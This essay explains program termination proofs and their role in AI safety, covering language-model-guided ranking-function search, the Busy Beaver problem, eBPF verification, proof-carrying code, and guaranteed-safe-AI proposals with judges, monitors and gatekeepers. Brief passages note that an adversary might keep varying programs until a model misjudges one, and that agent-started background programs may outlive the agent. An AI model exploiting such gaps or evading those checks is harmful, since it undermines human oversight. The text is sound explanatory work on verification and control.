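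A proof is worth requiring even if a model is almost always right, because its accuracy on competition programs may not carry over to the programs an AI system will encounter. This is a particular concern if whoever writes those programs benefits when a bad one gets through. They could try variations of a program until the model misjudges one, which wouldn't work against a sound proof checker. The competition's programs are also public, so the models may have seen them during training. Sultan and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because renaming the variables and functions made no difference.

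### Letting a model guess and a checker decide

A language model that often guesses right is also useful for finding proofs, because a wrong guess does no harm if something else checks it. Several systems from 2026 work this way.

*LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes LIFT, a system that prompts a language model for an upper limit on the number of passes a loop can make. A limit is easier to guess than an exact ranking function because it can be higher than necessary. For Euclid's algorithm, both b and 10b are valid limits. A sound procedure then tests the limit, and if the test fails, LIFT returns the reason for the failure to the model and requests another limit. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 programs halt, more than the other tools in the comparison. Its output is also close to what M needs, since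 a limit on the number of passes leads to a time bound if the time for each pass is also bounded.

Li and colleagues went back to exact ranking functions in a system called RAINFALL. It marks four places in the program's text, where the model has to fill in:

- variables that hold the old and new values of the ranking function;
- a line that saves the old value at the start of each pass;
- a line that calculates the new value at the end of the pass;
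- assertions that the value falls, that it is not negative when a pass starts, and that the loop ends once it is.

RAINFALL then checks that the model has not changed the rest of the program and that no assertion is missing, and uses UAutomizer to check that every assertion always holds. If UAutomizer finds an input that breaks an assertion, the model gets that input and tries again, up to five times.

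The loop in which x rises before it falls shows why all three checks are necessary. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model changes the line x = x − y to x = x − 1, so x is a valid ranking function, but for a different program. In another, the model never asserts that x falls in the second phase, so its assertions would also hold for a loop that never ends. In a third, it uses x − 2 as the ranking function instead of x, but x − 2 is already negative when x is 1 and the loop still has a pass to make.

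With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved that 333 of 358 programs halt, 302 of them at the first attempt. PROTON, which also won the termination category in 2026, managed 311, and the two together 346. On 170 of the programs, Li and colleagues compared several models:

| Model | Programs proved (of 170) | Average cost per program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 163 | $0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 161 | $0.015 |
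| Claude Opus 4.7 | 160 | $0.29 |
| MiniMax V2.7 | 156 | $0.04 |
| Qwen-Plus V3.6 | 138 | $0.08 |

They also ran LIFT on these 170 programs with the DeepSeek model, and it proved that 140 of them halt. The original test used a different budget, and one of its 171 programs does not halt.

The blind searches in M and AIXItl would have to try an astronomical number of texts before reaching proofs like these, while RAINFALL needs at most six guesses, for a few cents. But the tested programs are short, each contains a single loop, and Li and colleagues selected only programs that halt. They also assume that numbers never grow too large for the computer's memory cells, though such overflow can change whether a real program halts. Because of the cost, they did not test the full SV-COMP collection. Given these limits, their 93% does not mean that a model can now prove nearly everything it can predict.

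Checking can also fail. A proof checker always halts on a finished formal proof, but UAutomizer has to determine whether the assertions hold in every reachable state, and RAINFALL gives it 60 seconds. With DeepSeek, RAINFALL failed to prove termination for nine of the 170 programs. Three of those nine had correct ranking functions, which UAutomizer confirmed when given ten minutes.

### Where the models need help

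Medley and Manolios combined ACL2s with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-32B. The model proposes a ranking function, and ACL2s tries to prove that the function decreases. If the proof fails, ACL2s looks for a counterexample to send back to the model.

One of the hardest problems for gpt-oss-120b was a function that replaces a by 3a and b by 2b while a is positive and less than b. Both numbers grow, but b/a shrinks by a third each time. In two of twenty attempts, the model found a suitable ranking function, which is the whole part of 3b/a while the process runs and 0 once it stops. Each step lowers 3b/a by b/a, which is more than 1 because a is less than b, so the whole part falls too. From a = 1 and b = 10, its values are 30, 20, 13, 8, 5, 3 and 0.

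To make sure the models had not memorised solutions, Medley and Manolios also generated new functions by combining old ones. The simplest combination takes an extra input that determines which of two functions to run. Adding the ranking functions of the two parts gives a ranking function for the combination. Yet gpt-oss-120b often failed on a combination even though it could solve both parts separately, and explaining in the prompt how the parts fit together hardly helped.

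ACL2s is good at this step. In the best arrangement, ACL2s split each function into its loops, the model found a ranking function for each loop that ACL2s could not handle, and ACL2s assembled the complete proof. This solved 39% more of the combined problems than the better model did without ACL2s, and more than three times as many as ACL2s's built-in analysis did alone. Both models are weaker than the best available, so this may be weak evidence of how well a newer model would do without such help.

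When searching for termination proofs on hard problems, gpt-oss-120b sometimes got stuck trying the same formula with the constant 3,121, then 3,122, then 3,123, until it reached the limit on how much text it could process. Medley and Manolios counted these attempts as failures.

### The Busy Beaver as a yardstick

The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, covers every program of a given size rather than a selection made for a competition. The problem is to find the longest run of any Turing machine with n states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape and eventually halts. This requires knowing which of the machines halt. The longest run takes 6 steps for two states, 21 for three and 107 for four. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state record holder in 1989, but the proof that no other five-state machine halts later came only in 2024.

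There are about 1.7 × 10^13 rule tables for five-state machines. Many differ only in the names of the states or in rules that the machine never uses, so it is enough to add each rule when a run first needs it. This left about 181 million machines for Blanchard and colleagues to decide. The great majority soon halt or fall into a simple repeating pattern. For most of the others, a program found a set of tape contents that the machine can never leave and in which it never halts. Tools that prove that C programs run forever use the same idea. A contributor known only as mxdys wrote the whole argument for the proof checker Coq, including proofs that the programs that classify the machines never give a wrong answer.

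The record machine turns out to follow a rule much like the Collatz loop:

```
x = 0
while x does not leave remainder 2 when divided by 3:
    if x is divisible by 3:  x = (5 * x + 18) / 3
    else:                    x = (5 * x + 22) / 3
```

The values are 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves remainder 2, so the machine halts. The run itself proves termination, so no ranking function is needed.

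One of the six-state machines, called Antihydra, is equally simple to describe:

```
n = 8
balance = 0
while balance >= 0:
    if n is even:  balance = balance + 2
    else:          balance = balance - 1
    n = 3 * n / 2, rounded down
```

Antihydra halts if the odd values of n ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one, which is when the balance, twice the number of even values minus the number of odd ones, falls below zero. People have followed it for billions of values, and the balance has risen above a billion. If odd and even values were as random as coin tosses, a balance of H would have a chance of about 0.618^H of ever falling below zero, which for a billion is less than one in 10^200,000,000. Almost anyone would therefore predict that Antihydra runs forever. But the values of n are not random, and nobody knows how to prove that the balance will never fall below zero.

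The six-state busy beaver value cannot be settled until somebody proves whether Antihydra and similar machines halt. There is no evidence that ordinary mathematics cannot decide Antihydra, and a proof may just be hard to find. The smallest machines whose halting is known to be undecidable in ZF, assuming ZF is consistent, have hundreds of states.

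## Can code be guaranteed to stop without a proof search?

Nobody knows whether Antihydra halts, but anyone can write a version of it that does. All it takes is a counter:

```
def limited(p, x, limit):
    run p on x for at most limit steps
    if p has finished:
        return its output
    return "timeout"
```

This program halts for every `p`, `x` and `limit`, because the number of steps left falls by one each time, as in the countdown loop. The proof doesn't depend on `p`, so no proof search is needed. Designers can also use a language that allows only halting programs, or have an inspector reject any program it cannot show will halt.

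### What a step limit leaves open

A step limit guarantees halting by changing what the program computes, and the designer has to decide how, including how many steps to allow. No algorithm can calculate a sufficient limit for every halting program, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Hutter's algorithm M avoids this calculation by doubling the limit after each failure, but without a final limit, that method would never halt when given a program that runs forever.

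A timeout usually shows only that the program did not halt within the step limit. It shows that the program never halts only if someone has already proved that every halting program of that kind stops within the limit, as Blanchard and colleagues did for five-state Turing machines.

The designer must also choose what to return after a timeout. AIXItl gives a late program a rating of 0. DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates if the search reaches its limit without finding a proof. If the program controls a machine, returning nothing is also a choice, because the machine will keep doing whatever it was doing.

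The hardest decision may be how to handle half-finished work. Suppose a program transfers money by subtracting it from one account and then adding it to another. If the counter runs out between the two steps, the money disappears. Databases avoid this by preparing all the changes separately and making them take effect together. That doesn't work for actions outside the computer, such as sending an email or starting a motor.

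### Languages that only accept halting functions

Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda are languages for writing both programs and proofs, and they normally accept a function only if it halts on every input. They need this rule to keep their proofs sound. In Lean, a proof is a kind of program, and Lean's *Recursive Definitions* explains that unrestricted recursion would allow circular proofs, in which a statement is used to prove itself. A post on the Lean blog shows how a function that never returns could be used to prove that 1 = 0.

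The simplest way to satisfy the rule is structural recursion, in which a function calls itself only on a piece of its input. For example, a list that isn't empty consists of one element and a shorter list, and a whole number above zero is one more than a smaller whole number. Since the pieces get smaller and eventually run out, the calls must end. Lean accepts this function, which lists the numbers below n:

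```
def countdown (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0      => []
  | n' + 1 => n' :: countdown n'
```

It rejects this one:

```
def countdown2 (k : Nat) : List Nat :=
  if k == 0 then []
  else
    let m := k - 1
    m :: countdown2 m
```

Both functions turn 3 into the list 2, 1, 0. In the accepted version, the pattern `n' + 1` shows that n' is a piece of n. In the rejected version, m is the result of a subtraction, and structural recursion does not use any facts about subtraction.

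Lean first tries structural recursion on each input, then looks for a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every call. Both attempts fail for `countdown2`, so Lean reports an error and the programmer has to prove that k − 1 < k. That is false when k is 0, because Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so the proof has to use the fact that the function has already returned when k is 0. *構造的再帰 (Structural Recursion)*, the Japanese version of the Lean manual chapter that contains this example, says that the function certainly halts and that a small change to the definition helps.

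Lean's *Well Founded Recursion* describes structural recursion as a requirement on a function's text, whereas the falling-quantity method needs an argument about what the function does. The check for structural recursion therefore always finishes, but it rejects many ordinary programs. According to the tutorial *Termination and Well-Founded Recursion*, these include Euclid's algorithm and binary search. In Euclid's algorithm, the remainder is smaller than the number it comes from but isn't a piece of it, so the programmer must supply the ranking function. Rocq's basic rule requires one particular input to shrink at every call, while Agda can also combine several inputs in dictionary order.

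A programmer who has no termination proof can mark a Lean function as `partial`. Lean will then run it, but proofs cannot use its definition. Anyone who relies on Lean for a halting guarantee therefore has to check that the program contains no `partial` functions.

### What a total language cannot express

If every program in a language halts, the language cannot contain its own interpreter, a program that runs any program of the language on any input. With an interpreter, one could write the program `d` from the diagonal argument in the language, and `d` would then have to differ from itself.

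To write the Collatz loop in Lean as an ordinary function that runs until n reaches 1, a programmer would have to prove the Collatz conjecture. The usual remedy is to add an input, often called fuel, that falls by one at each call. The function then satisfies the rule for structural recursion, whatever else it does, and returns "timeout" when the fuel runs out. The same method works for an interpreter, so a programmer can still run any computation in a total language for a chosen number of steps.

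Some programs, such as web servers, are not supposed to stop. A programmer can write a total function that handles a single request and leave the endless loop to a program outside the language.

### Longer than the age of the universe

The guarantee that a program halts doesn't say when. The standard example is the Ackermann function, based on one that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1928. It takes two whole numbers:

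```
A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)                  if m > 0
A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))        if m > 0 and n > 0
```

The function halts on every input because each recursive call lowers the pair (m, n) in dictionary order. Either m falls, or m stays the same and n falls. Lean and Agda accept functions whose recursive calls decrease in this way.

A(3, 3) is 61, but A(4, 2) is 2^65536 − 3, a number with 19,729 digits. Each step raises a number by at most one, so computing A(4, 2) with these rules takes more than 10^19,000 steps. A machine that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36.

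A stricter language could allow only loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. This would exclude the Ackermann function, which grows faster than anything such loops can compute. But these loops can still compute a tower of 65,536 twos, so the restriction would not keep running times practical. An AI system that has to wait for an answer would still need a time bound or a clock.

### How Linux decides which programs to admit

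Linux routinely checks that certain programs will halt. Its eBPF system lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as filtering network traffic or monitoring other software. A program that looped forever there could freeze the computer, so a verifier in the kernel inspects each eBPF program before it runs and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe.

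eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains that the verifier goes through a program's instructions and tracks the range of values each variable may have. If a value lies between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it exceeds 20, the verifier examines one case with 10 to 20 and another with 21 to 30. Before Linux 5.3, it rejected every program with a loop. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but it normally has to check every pass. Checking 100 passes of a 20-instruction loop with a few branches uses a few thousand of the million instructions that the verifier will examine.

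The verifier thus has its own step limit and refuses any program that exceeds it. The countdown from 1,000,000 needs at least a subtraction and a jump on each pass, so following it would take about two million instructions. The verifier would refuse it, although one sentence is enough to prove that it halts. A program from a user without special privileges can be at most 4,096 instructions long, according to the kernel's *bpf design QA*.

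Programmers have found ways around these limits. They can split a program into several parts that jump to one another, and the verifier checks each part separately. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) reports that the developers of BMC, a program that speeds up a widely used data store, had to split it into seven parts. Programmers can also use `bpf_loop`, a kernel function that runs a given piece of code a given number of times. The loop itself is then part of the kernel, so the verifier can establish immediately that it will end. A 2021 LWN article on the function predicted that the verifier's other limits would prevent nested loops from running nearly forever.

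In *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023), Jia, Sahu and colleagues wrote a program with nested calls to `bpf_loop` that passed the verifier and ran for 800 seconds while holding one of the kernel's locks. They calculated that a similar program could run for millions of years. Four nested loops of a million passes each make 10^24 passes, which would take about 30 million years at a billion passes a second.

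### Why Linux doesn't just use a clock

A timer would detect such a program, but the kernel can't safely interrupt it at an arbitrary moment. Alden (2025), in *A possible path for cancelable BPF programs*, explains that the program may be holding a lock, which keeps other parts of the kernel waiting until the program releases it. Juntong Deng proposed keeping a table of everything a program holds, so the kernel could release it all. A reader of Alden's article objected that releasing a lock in the middle of a change might leave the data permanently inconsistent, which could be worse than waiting.

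Raj Sahu's *Fast-Path approach for BPF program Termination* avoids this table. The verifier has already checked that every path through the program releases the resources it holds. Sahu therefore proposes to replace the slow kernel functions that a running program calls with versions that return almost immediately. The program then quickly runs its remaining instructions, including its own clean-up. In a later patch, Sahu and Chintamaneni start this procedure when the kernel detects that a program has stalled. Their method needs at least one free processor.

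Jia and colleagues would go further and enforce termination with a timer instead of proving it. They propose writing kernel programs in the safe part of the language Rust, whose compiler would prove that the programs don't access memory improperly. The timer would end any program that runs too long.

### Safe programs that the verifier refuses

The verifier also rejects some safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* examined 72 changes that developers of well-known eBPF projects had made to get their programs past the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases.

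Many false rejections concern memory rather than halting. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) describe a program that writes two pieces of data into an 800-byte space. The first takes up u bytes, and the second takes up at most 800 − u. The verifier records that u and 800 − u each lie between 0 and 800 but not that they are connected. It therefore calculates that the second piece might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program. In other cases, the verifier examines a branch that can never run and finds an error there. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe test programs that the standard verifier rejects for this reason, and a modified verifier that accepts them all.

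Developers are working on both problems. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) presents an analysis that works out beforehand how a loop's variables change. If i starts at 0 and rises by one until it reaches 1,000, the verifier can examine all values from 0 to 999 together and finish after two visits to the loop instead of 1,000. The analysis cut the number of instructions examined by more than half for 89 of 382 programs that are laborious to verify. But of the roughly 6,700 programs in the full test, 38 that the existing verifier accepts failed with the new analysis. The analysis was still unfinished in 2026, and it handles only variables that change by a constant amount.

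For the memory problem, Hao Sun's *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (November 2025) proposes leaving the proof search to a program outside the kernel. When the verifier gets stuck, that program looks for a proof of the missing fact, and the kernel only checks it. This allowed 403 of 512 previously rejected programs to pass. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026), which also proposes separating proof search from proof checking, describes the kernel as still doing both.

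Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in Sun's checker, some of which would let a forged proof through. They wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs. Since a malicious user might submit a proof designed to keep the checker running, Keel also limits its time and memory in proportion to the size of its input. It uses counters that fall before every loop that depends on the input, which let Cai and colleagues prove that it always halts in linear time. In their tests, Keel accepted every valid proof that Sun's checker had accepted, and 16 that it had wrongly rejected.

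### Would AI systems that halt be easier to verify?

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, argue that designers should build halting into AI systems from the start. They assume people have a judge, a program that receives an AI system's input and output and decides whether the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge always accepts its outputs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned in this sense.

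Melo and colleagues therefore want to start with simple components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. This is easy for halting. A layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, and so does any finite stack of layers. If the network's input always has L bits, one can run it on all 2^L inputs and submit every output to the judge, so alignment becomes decidable. The method is harder to apply to alignment, because two harmless components may be harmful together. Melo and colleagues leave its application to language models for future work.

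Since 2^L checks are usually too many, they also propose a filter:

```
def filtered(i):
    o = M(i)
    if judge(i, o) accepts:
        return o
    return a default output that the judge accepts
```

If M and the judge both halt, `filtered` is aligned by construction, and nobody has to analyse M. But the filter requires every input to have an acceptable output that the system can find. A chatbot can refuse to answer, but a program landing an aircraft may have no harmless default. Melo and colleagues recognise that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty.

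They also make a much stronger claim, that making it decidable whether a system halts makes its other properties decidable too, especially alignment. This is false if "halts" only means that the system finishes on every input. Take any program M that receives no input, and define:

```
def P(n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has halted:
        return a forbidden output
    return a harmless output
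```

P halts for every n, since it simulates only n steps of M, and it can be written in Lean by structural recursion on n. If M halts after 500 steps, P returns the forbidden output for every n from 500 upwards, but if M never halts, P never returns it. So an algorithm that could decide whether P ever returns the forbidden output would also decide whether M halts, and no algorithm can do that for every M.

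The claim holds under the stronger condition that a single step limit T applies to all inputs, which some of Melo and colleagues' examples satisfy. The system can then read at most T symbols before it stops, so only finitely many cases need checking. P doesn't satisfy this condition because its running time grows with n. As with the machines with finite memory, the finite number of cases makes the problem decidable, but checking them all is just as impractical. Melo and colleagues suggest that about 2^80 cases would be tractable, but that many cases cover only 80 bits of input, or ten characters of text.

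Fixing the size of one system does not settle the question for systems of every size. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, uses a theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot to argue that no algorithm can certify safe behaviour across all finite hardware configurations. P gives an idea of why. If n is the amount of memory, P can be harmless on every machine people have tested and still misbehave on a larger one.

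### Judging one run at a time

If P always halts, someone can find out what it does for a particular n by running P(n), waiting for it to finish and showing the output to the judge before anyone acts on it. A program that may run forever might never produce an output to judge. Halting doesn't make it possible to decide whether P ever misbehaves, but the filter only needs to check the output for the given n, not predict what P does on other inputs.

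This only works if the program has no effect on the world before the judge has seen its output. An agent that acts while it runs needs a judge for every action, and a series of actions may do harm even if each looks acceptable by itself. A judge that examines the whole history can stop the next action but cannot undo the previous ones.

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, by subtracting a penalty from its reward that grows with time and eventually exceeds anything it could gain. They write that this guarantees halting. Unlike a counter outside the system, though, the penalty guarantees halting only if the system really maximizes the reward they specify, and whether a system pursues its specified goal is what they set out to verify.

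### Where present AI systems stand

A language model writes text one token at a time. It does a bounded amount of work for each token, because its network has a fixed number of layers and it can take only a limited amount of text into account. But the whole answer isn't guaranteed to end, because the model stops when it produces a special end-of-text token, and it may never produce one. As Melo and colleagues note, the software that runs the model therefore stops it after a fixed number of tokens.

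Some methods keep a model from stopping when it otherwise would. Melo and colleagues describe one that improves a model's reasoning by replacing the token that would end its thinking with the word "Wait".

An AI agent adds another loop:

```
while the task is not finished:
    ask the model for the next action
    carry out the action
    add the result to the history
```

Each call to the model halts, but the agent may keep requesting actions forever. Limiting the number of calls stops the outer loop only if every action also finishes. If an action runs a program that the model has just written, that program needs its own time limit. Any background programs it starts may keep running after the agent has stopped, unless the time limit covers them too.

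## What do current proposals want proved before code runs?

A time limit ensures that a program written by a model will stop, but it does not keep the program from deleting files before then. Several proposals therefore require a proof that the program obeys certain rules before it runs. Halting can be one of these rules, but most concern what the program does while it runs.

These proposals all divide the work the same way. An AI system that nobody has to trust writes the program and searches for the proof, which may take a lot of computation. A small, trusted proof checker then checks the proof, and the program may run only if the proof passes. Sun's proposal for the Linux verifier has the same structure, and the idea dates from the 1990s.

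### Proof-carrying code

George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted an operating system's kernel to run small programs written by its users. Their main example was the packet filter, a program that selects which network packets an application receives. The kernel could check every memory access while the filter runs, but this is slow. It could accept only programs signed by trusted people, but those people can make mistakes. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the user send a proof along with the program.

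Suppose a user wants to add up the n numbers in a packet. The kernel first publishes its policy:

```
promise:  n ≥ 0, and positions 0 to n − 1 of the packet are readable
rule 1:   read only readable positions
rule 2:   every loop has a whole number that is never negative when
          a pass starts and that falls on every pass
```

Necula and Lee's policies contained rules like the first. The second is an addition that shows how halting fits in. The user writes this program:

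```
i = 0
total = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + packet[i]
    i = i + 1
return total
```

The exchange then has five steps.

1. The user adds two notes to the loop. One states that i is always between 0 and n when the program reaches the loop test. The other names n − i as the number that falls.
2. The user's software works out what must be true for the program to obey the policy:

```
at the start:     0 ≤ 0 ≤ n
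reading:          if 0 ≤ i < n, then position i is readable
after each pass:  if 0 ≤ i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n
halting:          if 0 ≤ i < n, then n − i ≥ 0 and n − (i + 1) < n − i
```

3. The user proves these conditions and sends the program, the notes and the proof to the kernel.
4. The kernel works out the conditions again from the program it received and checks the proof against them. It can't take the user's list on trust, because the user might have proved the conditions for a different program.
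5. If the proof is valid, the kernel runs the program as often as it likes, with no further checks. Otherwise it refuses.

If the user forgets the line `i = i + 1`, the program reads position 0 forever. It still satisfies rule 1 and the first three conditions. Only the halting condition fails, because n − i must get smaller on each pass through the loop, and here it stays the same.

Necula's original policy would accept this endless loop. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) proves that an accepted program reads only valid memory and, if it terminates, ends in a state that satisfies the policy. Necula and Lee avoided the problem in their packet filters by allowing only forward jumps. Each instruction then runs at most once, so every filter halts without needing a proof. They noted that a policy could also limit resource use. *Proof-carrying Bytecode* (Gilmore and Prowse) describes such a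 system for Java, in which each program comes with a proof of how much of a resource it will use, and the receiving computer blocks it if that is too much.

The method needs no protection against tampering. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the altered program still obeys the policy. Checking a filter's proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than those that relied on run-time checks. The guarantee depends on the packet meeting the conditions the kernel is supposed to ensure, and Appel and Felten (2001) discuss how to reason about whether the host meets its obligations.

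Necula and Lee's software found the proofs for their filters automatically, but the two researchers considered proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use. Someone has to find the notes for each loop, which Necula calls very difficult in general. The newer proposals assume that AI will do this work.

### Hardware that refuses unproved code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose applying the kernel's rule to all powerful hardware. A computer chip would run a program only if the program came with a proof that it meets the specification for that chip. Other machines would check individual actions in the same way, so a drone would need a proof before it took off. AI systems could write the program and the proof but not the checker, and people would write the specification with the help of AI.

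Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and spreads it with drones. In their scheme, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any stage.

In current proposals, the proof is about a program or an action, and generally not about a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy for formal verification. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then have AI write the algorithms as ordinary code or extract that code from the trained network. The network would not be deployed.

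If nobody finds a proof, the code doesn't run. The program has to be proved to halt only if the specification requires it.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that building systems with proven safety properties is the only path to controllable AI with human-level general intelligence. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find out how.

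If a finite computer with a complete formal description can never reach a harmful state, a list of all the states it can reach proves this. But even for a small memory, that list may be impossibly long. Failing to find a proof after a year's search doesn't show that the program has a flaw. A rule requiring proof before code runs would therefore also block safe programs whose proofs are too hard to find. An attacker looking for a flaw has to search too.

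### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about code alone cannot show that a self-driving car won't hit anyone, since that also depends on the road and the people on it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
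- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored this framework, but it is broader than the one the two proposed on their own. The verifier may examine the AI system or each of its outputs, and the AI may remain a neural network that nobody understands. For example, if a planning system proposed a route, the verifier could check only the route.

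The framework also accepts less than a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary tests near the bottom. At level 6, the verifier would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever, but there is no guarantee of how much it will have covered by any given time. At level 8, it can calculate how much remains. At level 9, it establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, and a complete proof makes that limit zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees.

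A proof relative to a world model is only as good as the model. Suppose a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that in the real world

```
probability of meeting the specification  ≥  (1 − ε)^n
```

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives at least 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. Reaching 99% over 1,000 steps requires an ε of at most about one in 100,000. A more powerful proof search does not change these numbers, because the proof is already complete.

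If the guarantee fails while the system is running, switching everything off may be dangerous, as in a moving car. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the world model is wrong, and a backup system that can take over. The backup would meet a smaller specification under weaker assumptions about its surroundings. For example, the backup might be able to stop the car safely but not drive it to its destination.

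Another suggestion is to approve a system only for a limited period. If the verifier has not reapproved it by the end of that period, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. The limit makes verification easier because the verifier has to check only what can happen before the deadline.

Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI hardware that provably stops working after a set time as one of the easier early goals. The proof is about the timer, and the hardware would stop any program, including one that nobody can prove halts. Another of their examples is translating a program from C into Rust, which requires a proof that the translation is equivalent to the original. If equivalence covers halting, a faithful translation of a program that loops forever will also loop forever, unless the specification separately rules that out.

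### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Dalrymple also led Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. At first it aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

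Both parts of the plan have changed. Ammann, who now directs the programme, explains in *Safeguarded AI*, its revised thesis of May 2026, that AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for training specialised models to developing tools. According to ARIA (2025), the programme would probably not have selected any of the teams that applied for the money, because many of the capabilities they were to develop now seemed likely to arrive anyway. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme has turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

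The properties to be proved vary with the application. For software, they may include correctness or a limit on the worst-case running time. For a system that acts in the physical world, one possibility is an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with the system doing nothing. The proof may be about a program, a piece of hardware, a recommended plan, or a controller that contains a neural network.

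For neural controllers, an ordinary proof may be too hard to find. Ammann proposes certificates that are much easier to check than to find, such as Lyapunov functions, which resemble the ranking functions in termination proofs. Suppose a controller reduces a machine's deviation x from its target temperature by 20% each minute. Then x² is a Lyapunov function, because it is never negative and falls by 36% each minute. From a deviation of 10 degrees, the machine is within one degree of the target after 11 minutes. Unlike a ranking function, x² takes fractional values and never reaches zero, so it proves that the machine approaches the target temperature, not that anything halts. For a complicated controller, a second neural network can learn a suitable function, and a checker must then confirm that the function falls wherever it should.

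Ammann also describes systems in which one certificate covers the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. This could allow a main controller that nobody can verify by itself, provided the monitor always switches to the backup in time. The programme is also developing a proof database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. But the programme has no general rule against running unproved AI systems, so what happens without a proof depends on whoever deploys the system.

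### How far machines have come at finding proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic partly because AI had become better at proving theorems. In 2020, OpenAI's model GPT-f proved 56.5% of the theorems in a test from Metamath, a library of formal proofs. Two years later, a system from Meta proved 82.6%. Tegmark and Omohundro expected further gains from splitting proofs into parts. A blind search for a proof of 100 bits has to consider about 2^100 texts, or 10^30. If an intermediate statement divides the proof into two halves of 50 bits, the two searches together consider only 2 × 2^50, or about 2 × 10^15. Finding the right intermediate statement is hard, but they hoped language models could do it because these models can plan a proof informally first.

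Machine-written formal proofs are no longer unusual. AI agents wrote most of the Lean code that Duclaux and colleagues used to check their results about cooperating programs. RAINFALL's success with short loops shows that models can find termination proofs for a few cents each. Neither result shows that AI can verify a large program in everyday use.

People have verified such software themselves, but with great effort. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Ammann reports that components of this kind withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter, but that the effort of proving them correct has scaled poorly with the size of the system. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the work on seL4 as "gargantuan". ARIA wants to find out whether AI can reduce this effort enough. Its *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether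 AI can help prove properties of production-grade software and hardware. The projects range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

Better AI most directly weakens the objection that proofs cost too much. If a proof that took experts years costs a few hundred pounds, developers could get proofs for many more programs and have them redone each time a program changes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verifying each new system to fall further once people have developed good specifications and methods, because later systems can reuse them.

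### Neural networks

It is less clear that making proofs easier to produce would help with neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that networks are powerful because they learn easily, and that once a network has learned an algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as well. If so, replacing the network with code would not reduce performance.

Any neural network is already an ordinary program, consisting mostly of multiplications and additions, so rewriting it in another language doesn't alone make it easier to verify. The new program also needs a structure that makes a proof possible, and nobody knows whether everything a language model can do can be written that way. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an AI may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, and by then it might be too late. They hope that a different AI could extract the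 knowledge by examining the network from outside.

Checking a network's outputs avoids the need to verify the network itself, if there is a clear standard for each output. If a network writes a sorting program, the checker can ignore the network and verify the program. If it gives medical advice, the checker needs a world model that includes the patient and a specification of good advice, and the difficulty is in producing these rather than in verifying the network.

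### Can people trust the checker?

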